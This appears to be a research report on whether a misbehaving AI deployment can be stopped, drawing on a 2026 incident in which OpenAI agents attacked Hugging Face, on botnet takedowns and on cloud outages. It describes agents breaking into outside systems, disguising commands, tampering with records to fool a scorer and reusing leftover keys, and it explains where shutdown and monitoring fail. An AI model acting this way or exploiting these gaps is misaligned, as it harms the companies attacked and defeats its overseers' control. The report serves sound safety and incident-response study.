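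The last checkpoint shows how hard it is to verify a shutdown. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced, in an update to its first disclosure, that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. A day later, staff found another checkpoint from the same family still serving a little traffic. The announcement was not necessarily wrong, because this checkpoint may not have been a copy of the main model. But OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down on 23 July, and it also says it stopped all training and inference for the main model on 25 July, so "shut down" evidently meant something less than a complete, checked halt.

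### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its servers first disclosed secrets to the agents at 04:38 on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. That was about 58 hours after the first disclosure. OpenAI began stopping its agents about 205 hours after the first disclosure, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

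It is less clear how long Hugging Face took to notice. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's own disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a later date. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had produced signals, but nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

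Fifty-eight hours was still slow compared with the agents, which took under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several clusters. Hugging Face's response may also be only part of the reason the attack ended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, before the last recorded action. METR does not know why.

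AI helped the defenders considerably. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorted the company's security alerts, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Other responders could face the same problem, and it would be worse if the only model they could use was the one they had to shut down.

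Neither company could identify the source of the attack on its own. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how they made the connection three days later, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. For a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face did not know whom to call, and OpenAI, which could stop the agents, did not know they had attacked anyone.

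### Footholds at other companies

OpenAI could stop the agents on its own machines, but the agents had also left files and programs in other people's accounts. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had entered. They used one account to relay traffic and stage their attack, and another to store data. They only read from the other two.

One foothold was an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform for AI. The agents gained full control of the customer's container and launched attacks on Hugging Face from it. Modal said the platform itself was not compromised. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered some of the agents' logs from this foothold while it was fighting the intrusion. If someone had simply wiped the container, that evidence might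 have been lost.

The agents also had a foothold in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where they stored credentials and attack tools from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI arranged to preserve the publicly accessible files and then remove them. It found the Hugging Face credentials among these files.

The work that fell to outside companies varied a great deal:

- Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens.
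- JFrog, which develops Artifactory, had to patch it. According to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff.
- The owners of the other services received notices from OpenAI about accounts on their systems whose credentials were exposed on the internet.

The agents also passed messages through ordinary public websites, such as text-sharing and screenshot sites. OpenAI found no break-ins at these sites, so their owners had nothing to repair. Anyone trying to cut off the agents' communications from outside would have had to block services that many other people use.

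Stopping every agent at OpenAI would not have removed these footholds. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds, and someone at Hugging Face had to remove it. Earlier agents had also left a signing key and code inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Shutting down only the first model would not have prevented this.

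The replicas were case A, as defined earlier, because they all ran on OpenAI's systems. The footholds made the incident case B. OpenAI found some of the footholds only by investigating what the agents had done, and it relied on Hugging Face to confirm that the two companies were looking at the same attack.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change was to expand its monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It had focused this monitoring on models that write code for its staff. The monitors now also cover training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and OpenAI wants them to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

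The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The 30-minute rule for decisions then applies, so a pause should come within an hour of the flag, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

The rule would have made an even bigger difference on 27 June. The staff on call knew that the alert was real, but judged that the run could continue. The new rule would have required a pause, because it lets a run continue only if the alert is shown to be false. This will sometimes stop harmless work, but pausing an internal test for a few hours does little harm compared with what happened in July.

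OpenAI's response plan will also specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the 5 July takedown failed when the company resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI is still developing some of the most useful tools. One would let responders halt every evaluation of one type across the company, and another would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two House Democrats on 2 September that it was still building automated shutdown, and that OpenAI did not give them the incident logs.

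OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The real alert came more than eight days after the breach. The estimate is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI now knows what to look for, and a monitor that catches this incident in hindsight may miss other kinds of misbehaviour. An alert a day before the breach might also have come too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents broke into about 44 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. And a page helps only if responders act on it, which they did not do in June.

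### Outside assessments

Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour much more closely than OpenAI's response. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They did not assess OpenAI's investigation or planned changes, and did not check the company's own report. CrowdStrike validated some key findings, but as a paid adviser. The delays calculated above therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's own account, although Hugging Face's records independently support the dates of the attack.

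METR also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands as different ones in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on agents' own records, and to keep logs where agents cannot write to them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use.

Journalists have been more critical of the response. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasises the signs that staff saw but did not act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and is still reviewing how it handled them.

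### How far the incident applies to other deployments

This was an internal research system, so in some ways it should have been easier to stop than a public one. A service running on several companies' clouds would involve more control planes, and its customers would want it to stay up. Stopping the research system delayed major training runs and the release of OpenAI's next model, Astra, but OpenAI did not have to cut off any customers.

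Detection might be faster in a public service, because OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, giving agents the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

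The agents do not appear to have resisted shutdown. They tampered with records mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. There are also no reports that a copy of the weights left the company, so the incident never became case C. But OpenAI was slow to stop the agents, and a system that was trying to survive could have used the same eleven days to copy itself elsewhere.

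Published timelines from other incidents would help show whether OpenAI's delays were unusual. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing, so some of the evidence may already exist. A better test would be for outsiders to plant an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour in a running deployment, without warning the responders, and time how long they take to pause it and find every replica. If several operators could do this within an hour or two, Vermeer's confidence in case A would be justified. If they took days, faster switches would help little until operators noticed and acted on problems sooner.

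## Finding every copy: evidence from botnet takedowns

OpenAI's replicas all ran on the company's own machines, so once it decided to act, it knew roughly where to look. People disagree about what would happen if the copies were on other people's machines. Those who think a spreading system can't be reliably stopped expect responders to miss some copies, while those who want governments and companies to prepare in advance hope that enough organisations, acting together, could find the copies and keep them shut down.

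Nobody has yet had to hunt an AI system across the internet, but police forces and technology companies have hunted botnets for almost two decades. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, called bots, under one controller's command. Five large operations against botnets between 2009 and 2023 are well documented. In the most successful, defenders cut hundreds of thousands of bots off from their controllers within days. None of the five removed every copy of the malware, and the criminals behind four of the botnets later resumed their operations.

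### How botnets take orders

In the simplest design, the malicious program on each bot contains the address of a central server and regularly checks it for commands. Police can seize the server, or the company that hosts it can switch it off. The bots then sit idle unless the controller can give them a new address.

Some bots find their controller through generated domain names. Each bot uses the date to calculate a list of meaningless domain names and tries them in turn. The controller makes the same calculation, registers one of the names and leaves new orders there. Defenders respond by analyzing the bot's code, working out the coming days' names and registering them first. They point the names at a sinkhole, which is a server of their own that accepts the bots' connections but gives no orders. The sinkhole also records the address of every bot that connects, so defenders can estimate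 the size of the botnet and warn the owners of the infected computers.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes orders on to them, so there may be no central server that defenders can shut down to stop the network. Defenders instead feed the bots false list entries until the bots communicate only with machines the defenders control.

All these countermeasures isolate the bots but leave the malicious program running. To halt it, someone has to remove it from each computer. Defenders who have taken over the controller's servers may be able to send an uninstall command through the botnet's update system. Otherwise they depend on the computers' owners to remove it, and most owners don't know their machines are infected.

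### Conficker and the two missed names

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. According to *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by The Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, Conficker infected at least five million computers. Its early versions calculated 250 domain names a day. In early 2009, a group formed to register those names before Conficker's author could. Its members included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, the registries that run domains such as .com, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. The group had no official sponsor and relied on the registries' goodwill, and many of its members worked on it at night and at weekends.

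On 12 February the group announced itself, having already registered every domain name Conficker would calculate for the next ten days. Conficker's author was evidently watching. Four days later a new version appeared that could receive updates without using domain names. Within weeks came another, which from 1 April would calculate 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national, such as .in for India.

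The group had less than three weeks to enlist domain registries in over 100 countries, and ICANN had never tried to reach them all in an emergency. Most agreed to help. Some said they would need a court order to block a domain name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The group had worried that China would not cooperate, but it agreed quickly.

Meanwhile, the group twice failed to register a name it should have taken, on 10 and 17 March, and more bots upgraded themselves to the new version. At 250 names a day, the group had to register at least 7,750 names in March, so it missed no more than about one in 3,900. In the earlier calculation for a system at 40 sites, responders needed a failure rate of about one in 4,000 at each site to be 99 per cent sure of a complete stop. Conficker's defenders came close to that rate, but they had to maintain it with new names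 every day.

On 1 April the group blocked all the names. A week later the author sent an update anyway, through the new version's peer-to-peer links. The update installed a program that tricked people into buying fake antivirus software. Some members of the group had already suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy. Each bot tried only 500 of them a day, so the author would have reached only about 1 per cent of the bots by registering one name.

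Conficker's author then went quiet, and The Rendon Group could not say who the author was or why this happened. Members of the Conficker Working Group were proudest of having kept the author from using most of the botnet, and they considered not cleaning the infected computers their biggest failure. In *Conficker Sinkhole*, a presentation about the sinkhole servers, Zeigast said of the fight, "We're not winning, but we haven't lost." A year after Conficker appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried the early versions. Even though infected computers contacted the sinkholes every day, defenders did not know the number of copies to within a factor of two.

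Sinkholing also has to continue for as long as the bots exist, because they keep trying to connect. Registries soon asked how long they would have to go on, and some national registries later dropped out. An earlier effort had collapsed for this reason. In late 2008, the security company FireEye began registering domain names before the controllers of Srizbi, a spam botnet, could do so. FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks, and the controllers took the botnet back.

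### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, which thieves used to steal more than $100 million, was built to survive takedowns. eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* gives the official estimate of its size, 500,000 to 1 million computers. Shadowserver Foundation's *Gameover Zeus & Cryptolocker* describes a peer-to-peer network in which selected bots relayed traffic for the rest. If a bot lost contact with its peers, it fell back on 1,000 generated domain names a week. Critical orders carried a digital signature, so defenders who joined the network couldn't simply issue their own.

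Several attempts to take over the botnet had failed. Krebs on Security (2014), a news site, interviewed two of the people who planned the successful operation. One said the first attempt failed because the defenders hadn't known about the relay layer, which the bots could still use to reach their controllers. By 2014 the defenders had been studying the botnet for two and a half years.

The final operation took under a month from the first seizure. Caldwell (2014), in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus*, gives the sequence:

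- On 7 May, Ukrainian police seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk.
- On 19 May, American prosecutors obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, whom they accused of running the botnet.
- On 28 May, a US court allowed the government to redirect the bots to a substitute server.
- From 30 May, police in seven countries seized servers over a weekend while technical teams took control of the network.

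The technical teams had to corrupt the peer lists and take over the fallback domain names at the same time, because the bots could have used either channel to recover the other. Slides from Britain's National Crime Agency (2014) list six coordinated measures, including blocking the generated domain names at American internet providers. Europol's control room worked an early shift, and the FBI's worked a late one.

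Over that weekend the operation freed more than 300,000 computers. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014) summarises a later status report to the court, in which the government said that all or nearly all the active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. None of the other four operations has a better documented result. But the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31 per cent. The rest were still running the malicious program and would stay harmless only while someone kept the substitute server running.

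Accounts differ on how hard the criminals resisted. Caldwell said they tried countermeasures in real time over the weekend, while one of the planners told Krebs on Security that it was a surprise "that they didn't fight back". The two may have been watching different parts of the network. The same planner couldn't say when the defenders had gained control, because nobody could see the whole botnet. The defenders inferred success from the absence of changes. Responders checking that a rogue AI had stopped could face the same problem.

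Six weeks after the takeover, a new version of Gameover Zeus began spreading by spam. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* reports that this version had dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied on 1,000 generated domain names a day. Defenders still controlled the old network, so the criminals had to start again. When Dell SecureWorks sinkholed one of the new domains, only 177 infected computers contacted it in twelve hours. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* describes considerable growth later that month. A year later Bogachev was still free despite a $3 million reward, according to Fox-IT's *The Background of GameOver ZeuS* (2015).

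### Trickbot rebuilt in days, Emotet in months

Trickbot and Emotet were two of the largest botnets of 2020. Defenders attacked them only three months apart, but in different ways.

Microsoft led the action against Trickbot, which had infected over a million devices, according to Microsoft (2020). Its investigators had spent years cataloguing the botnet's servers, and they wanted to keep Trickbot's controllers from disrupting the November 2020 American election. The company obtained a court order and worked with telecommunications providers and a group that shares security information among banks. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that a Pentagon hacking unit also attacked the botnet.

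Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company initially identified 69 of the botnet's servers and disabled 62. The other seven were hijacked devices such as home routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off the owners. Trickbot's controllers then tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of those, bringing the total to 120 of 128, or 94 per cent, by 18 October.

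In some cases the defenders found a new server, identified its host, chose a legal route and shut the server down in under three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from them. If the 59 servers appeared over about a week and each lasted three hours, only about one would have been working at any given moment. Microsoft observed that the controllers seemed to be spending their time on rebuilding instead of new attacks, as Microsoft had wanted before the election.

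But the infected computers still had Trickbot on them, and the controllers were still free. IBM judged the takedown ineffective and found that the controllers had released a more persistent version. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries over the following eleven months. Disabling 94 per cent of the servers held Trickbot back for a few months at most. It was the most common malicious program in Check Point's rankings in May, June and September 2021.

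The Emotet operation targeted the bots as well as the servers. According to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), German investigators began work in August 2018, almost two and a half years before they acted. Authorities from eight countries took control of several hundred servers in the same week of January 2021 and brought the network down "from the inside", according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

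The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that foreign police used the botnet's own update system to disrupt it. They replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded at their next scheduled update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's controllers. Foreign police working with the FBI had identified about 1.6 million computers that Emotet appeared to have infected over the previous nine and a half months. Through its offices abroad, the FBI also told authorities in more than 50 countries which IP addresses at local hosting companies the criminals had compromised.

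The police file isolated the bots in January and halted them in April. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* says the file was set to remove Emotet at 1 pm on 25 April by each computer's own clock. SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million computers were affected. The file did not remove other malicious programs that Emotet had already installed, so a computer could still be part of someone else's botnet after Emotet was gone.

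Emotet returned in November 2021 through Trickbot, a botnet that had survived a weaker takedown than Emotet's. Ladutska and colleagues saw computers infected with Trickbot install a new version of Emotet, which then spread by spam as before. By March 2022 the new Emotet had about 130,000 bots, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022). That is about 8 per cent of the earlier 1.6 million, though the comparison is rough because the two counts cover different lengths of time. Ladutska and colleagues put Emotet's activity at half the old level or more within weeks of its return. WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023) adds that Emotet's operators later improved every part of the program.

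OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) says Ukrainian police identified two people involved in Emotet, but Security Magazine's *Emotet malware infrastructure seized after seven years* says police arrested them. Either way, enough people remained free to rebuild the botnet.

### Qakbot and Operation Endgame

By 2023 the FBI had made the uninstall command part of the takedown. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that the bureau gained access to Qakbot's servers, found more than 700,000 infected computers and redirected the botnet's traffic through its own machines. It used those machines to make the infected computers download a file that removed Qakbot. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia took part, and the authorities seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. American judges had signed the warrants, which are listed in the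 Justice Department's *Qakbot Resources*, only days before the takedown. The announcement does not give the length of the investigation or the number of computers cleaned, and it mentions no arrests.

In 2025, prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov with leading the group. According to the Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, the group continued without a botnet until at least January of that year. Its members allegedly flooded companies' staff with spam and tricked them into granting access to their computers. The indictment describes these attacks as a substitute for the botnet, but Lyons, a journalist at The Register, writes that the botnet itself was also back within three months of the takedown. By both accounts, the takedown disabled the botnet but did not stop its owner from seeking a replacement.

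Police have since moved towards attacking many botnets and their suppliers at once. *US indicts leader of Qakbot botnet linked to ransomware attacks* reports that Operation Endgame, an international effort, has seized more than 100 servers belonging to several botnets and to programs that install other malware. Trickbot was among the targets, years after Microsoft's operation. A joint attack makes sense after Emotet's return, because a botnet that has lost its own bots can't use another botnet's if that one is down too. Prosecutors are also pursuing more than $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from Gallyamov, which could have paid for new servers.

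### What the better operations had in common

| Operation | Preparation | Control of the bots' orders | Follow-up | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Almost none | Domain names only | Daily blocking, little cleaning | One update by peer-to-peer links; millions of copies stayed |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 2.5 years of study | All channels, over one weekend | Warnings to owners | A new, smaller botnet after six weeks |
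| Trickbot, 2020 | Years of cataloguing | None; servers disabled | Repeated court orders | The same botnet, within months |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 2.5 years | All bots that took the police file | Uninstall after three months | A new, smaller botnet after ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Not announced | Traffic through FBI servers | Uninstall at once | The same group, using other methods |

Five operations are too few to separate one cause from another, and the well-prepared ones also tended to have police powers. The clearest difference is between operations that took over the channel carrying a botnet's orders and those that only cut it. Trickbot's controllers were bringing up new servers within days of being cut off, because the bots would still accept their commands. The old GameOver Zeus network, whose channel was taken over, did not respond to its controllers' commands again during the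 weeks Dell SecureWorks monitored it.

Cutting off every communication channel at once mattered almost as much. The defenders against Conficker blocked its domain names but failed to stop its peer-to-peer links. The planners of the GameOver Zeus operation told Krebs on Security that attacks on a peer-to-peer network are "pointless" unless someone also deals with the fallback domain names. Acting on every channel requires a complete map of them, which took years to build. Responders to an AI incident that had been running for a week would not have that long, so they would need to do most of the mapping beforehand, by recording where models can run and whom to call at each place.

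Arrests are harder to judge, since none of the five takedowns caught the leader. The botnets' returns suggest that this was a serious gap. Ladutska and colleagues conclude that taking a botnet down is easier than keeping it down. If nobody is directing an AI system, there is no one to arrest, and the nearest equivalent is finding the stored copies of the weights from which it could restart. If a criminal group had stolen the weights, responders would need to make arrests and find the copies.

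### From bots to replicas

A replica of a large model should be much easier to find than a bot. The Rendon Group notes that Conficker escaped attention partly by using little of a computer's processing power and bandwidth. A large model needs several accelerators to run, so it can't escape attention this way. Renting those accelerators also produces a monthly invoice, even if the name on the account is false, whereas adding a home computer to a botnet produces no bill.

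The machines running an AI system would also be better managed than those in a botnet. Botnet defenders failed most often at cleaning infected computers, because these belonged to millions of people who didn't install updates. In January 2009, two months after Conficker appeared, one security company estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch against it. Data centres have staff on duty and contracts with their customers, so a cloud company would probably respond more like the hosting company that shut down a Trickbot server in six minutes than like the owner of an infected laptop.

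All five operations exploited the bots' need to contact other machines for orders. Without orders, a bot does little new harm, because a person elsewhere makes the decisions. But a replica with its own copy of the weights can make its own decisions, so cutting it off from the other replicas would not make it harmless. An uninstall command might also fail. Emotet's bots installed the police file because they accepted whatever the right server sent them, but a capable agent might inspect an unexpected update and refuse it.

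Some AI systems, however, do depend on a central point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left programs on other companies' machines, but the model directing them ran at OpenAI. The outside programs resemble bots, and stopping the model leaves them without instructions. Responders would therefore want to know early whether the weights had been copied elsewhere. The botnet record is fairly encouraging if they had not, but otherwise every machine with a copy of the weights could become a new controller.

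Speed also favours the agent. Conficker's author took four days to answer the group's announcement, and Trickbot's controllers needed time to set up each server and connect it to the bots. In Palisade's experiment, a model copied itself to a new country about every 54 minutes, although the researchers had made the machines easy to break into. Microsoft's three-hour response would have been too slow to keep up. Agents could also learn from the defenders, as botnet controllers did. GameOver Zeus's creators studied published research on their botnet and strengthened it after each attack, and members of the Conficker group feared that the worm's author was reading their mailing list, which had grown to at least 300 people. An agent could read each message on such a list as soon as it arrived, so responders would need a small group and a channel that the agent couldn't reach.

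Small models remove much of the advantage that hardware gives defenders. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. It would be poor at hacking by current standards, but it could keep files and credentials safe until a larger model has somewhere to run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that watermarks in a model's output and tools for detecting AI-written text might help locate copies. These methods would find only copies whose output defenders could see.

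Copies that are switched off are even harder to find. When Caldwell announced the GameOver Zeus results, the government expected the number of freed computers to rise as people turned their machines on, because a computer that is off can't contact a sinkhole. A file of weights on an idle disk also sends no signal, and it wouldn't show up in a bill for accelerators. Even a perfect search of running machines would miss these copies, so it would have to be repeated, perhaps for months.

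Cloud companies and police could test how far the botnet record applies to AI systems by running a search exercise. A test team would place harmless stand-in programs on rented accelerators and ordinary servers in several countries, using realistic false identities, and give the responders one address to start from. If the responders found every stand-in within a day or two, and none was running again three months later, it would look reasonable to hope that many organisations could clear a system that had spread widely but did not move during the search. The team would then repeat the exercise with an AI agent that moved the stand-ins during the search. If the responders found a much smaller share, takedowns of human-run botnets would be a poor guide to stopping a capable agent, and most of the effort should go into preventing the first copy from escaping.

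## Getting the stop order through: evidence from cloud and data centre failures

Once responders know where the replicas are, they still have to get a stop order to every machine, and the order has to take effect. Colgan and colleagues expect several controls to fail together, while people who trust existing controls assume that the clouds' stop commands will work when needed. Nobody has had to stop a large AI deployment during a cloud failure, but cloud companies publish detailed postmortems of their own outages. In several of these outages, customers' machines ran normally for hours while the commands for changing or deleting them were slow, unreliable or unavailable.

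### Why machines outlive their controls

Static stability keeps existing machines running when the control plane fails. AWS achieves this partly by avoiding circular dependencies, in which two services each depend on the other to recover. It also lets the data plane keep the last instructions it received from the control plane. For example, a physical server that hosts a customer's virtual machine holds its own copy of the routing information it needs, so traffic still flows if the control plane goes down.

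The drawback for a stop order is that the server may not receive updates. AWS's *Following best practices in designing resilient applications* warns that during a control-plane failure a server might not receive a new security group rule. A security group is a firewall around a virtual machine, and adding a rule to it is an ordinary way to isolate a replica. Listing and describing resources are also control-plane actions, so responders could lose the ability to see what is running just when they can't stop it.

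An operator who wants to cut off an agent in Frankfurt by removing its AWS permissions depends on a system in Northern Virginia. AWS has its single control plane for managing permissions in all its commercial regions there. Each region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the permissions data, and continues to do so if it loses contact with Virginia. According to AWS, long-term access keys would then work indefinitely, programs could obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours, and customers might be unable to remove anyone's permissions.

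### AWS in October 2025

AWS's Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, had a serious outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that updates the address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. The copies interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other services could not find the database. Engineers restored the address in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the effects lasted until the following afternoon.

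| Function | What happened | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines already running | No effect | |
| Starting new virtual machines | Failed or was unreliable | 14 hours |
| Changing the state of a machine whose server had lost its lease | Had to wait for a new lease | Up to 5 h 40 min |
| Signing in to the web console as an ordinary user | Failed more often than usual | 1 h 34 min |
| Obtaining temporary credentials | Errors in two separate periods | 1 h 28 min each |
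| Opening or updating a support case | Impossible | 2 h 52 min |

The third row matters most for a shutdown. AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes to track its virtual machines. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to run out during the outage. A server whose lease had run out needed a new one before its virtual machines could change state, which includes shutting down. Stopping a machine that night was probably unreliable but not impossible. AWS does not say how many shutdown commands got stuck, but some evidently went through, because AWS later had to process a backlog of network changes for machines that had terminated during the outage.

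When these leases expired, the virtual machines on the servers kept running, which is the purpose of static stability. A replica that can run only while somebody keeps renewing its lease would have stopped.

After the database came back, so many servers needed new leases that their requests timed out before the software could finish processing them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers took about three more hours to restore all the leases. An order to stop tens of thousands of machines at once would also send the control plane a surge of requests, so responders may do better to send the order in batches.

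Customers with no machines in Virginia had trouble too. In a status update quoted by ITWeb, AWS listed permission changes among the global features that rely on the region. Some customers also got errors when signing in to the console in other regions, even with the root credential, which has full control of an account.

In the earlier estimate, a prepared operator needed 55 minutes to stop a deployment on three clouds. If a stop command had reached AWS just as this outage began and had to wait for the last lease, the total would have been almost six and a half hours. The outage would also have hindered the agent, which could not have reliably started new machines in the region for most of that time, though it could have tried other regions.

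The virtual machines were healthy, so an engineer with a direct connection to one could probably also have logged in without using the control plane and ended the program running the replica. This works only if the engineer set up the connection beforehand and the agent has not taken over the machine.

### Machines that could not finish stopping

In May 2025, the process for stopping virtual machines failed during a Google Cloud outage. The outage began with Spot VMs, cheap virtual machines that Google can take back at short notice. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) explains that a configuration change accidentally turned off a setting that controlled how the system reported machines' states, so Spot VMs that had started to terminate could not finish. Google listed termination problems in 21 regions, including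 Oregon and Sydney.

The backlog of stuck machines slowed commands for every kind of virtual machine in some places. In the two worst-affected regions, Iowa and Northern Virginia, a typical command to create, modify or delete a machine took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours instead of minutes. Machines that nobody was trying to change ran normally throughout. The outage lasted 8 hours 42 minutes. Reversing the faulty change took only 26 minutes of this, but engineers did not start the reversal until more than six hours after the first alert.

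Google did not charge customers for the stuck machines, so the charges stopped before the machines had finished terminating. Google does not say whether customers' programs were still running on them. This shows a weakness in one of the checks described earlier, in which responders read billing records to confirm that nothing is still running. Responders would therefore want to check power draw or network traffic as well.

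### A change that spread in seconds

Google had another outage on 12 June 2025, this time because a faulty instruction spread too quickly. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy change containing blank fields was added to a Google database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the software that checks each request to Google Cloud crashed in every region.

Google had built a "red button" into the relevant code two weeks earlier, so that engineers could turn that part off in an emergency. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page that reproduces Google's incident report, gives the time each step took from the start of the outage:

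- Within 2 minutes, engineers were investigating.
- Within 10 minutes, they had found the cause.
- After about 25 minutes, the red button was ready to roll out.
- Within 40 minutes, they had finished rolling it out.
- After up to 2 hours 40 minutes, the last large region had recovered.

The button worked, but it took forty minutes to reach every region, far longer than the mistake had taken, even though Google had prepared it for exactly this code. That is still a good result for a worldwide emergency command, and probably a fair guide to what a well-prepared provider can do.

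The outage also showed that at least one channel at Google could reach every region in seconds. Google decided afterwards to spread such data in stages, checking for problems, which would slow a stop order sent that way. That is the right decision for ordinary changes, given failures like this one and CrowdStrike's. A provider that wants a fast worldwide stop will have to keep a separate, closely guarded channel for it.

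Google also plans to make the checking software "fail open", so that requests go through if the check breaks. In June the broken check caused Google to reject requests, and the affected services included the one for calling Gemini models. Failing open would keep customers' services running, but a stop order that relied on the check might stop working. If an operator had set an agent's quota to zero and the quota check then failed, the agent's requests could start going through again. Removing the agent's permissions as well would guard against this, provided the permission check did not also fail open.

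Google (2025) reported that the outage affected the console and the permissions service but not existing virtual machines and similar resources. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud. An operator in that position could have had replicas running normally but no reliable way to monitor or control them, and no explanation from Google.

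### Facebook locked out of its own data centres

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a Facebook engineer ran a command to measure spare capacity on the company's backbone, the private network linking its data centres. The command took down every backbone connection, and Facebook lost contact with all of its data centres. A tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug (Facebook, 2021).

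The failure then spread to the domain name system. Facebook's name servers were still running, but each was programmed to withdraw from the internet if it could not reach a data centre, and all of them did. Because domain names no longer worked, many of the tools engineers used to investigate outages failed too.

Facebook had out-of-band access, a separate route for managing machines when the main network is down. That route failed as well, and the company does not explain why. It had to send engineers to the data centres, where Facebook's security measures against intruders made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even for people standing next to them. The engineers had to activate special access procedures before they could restore the backbone.

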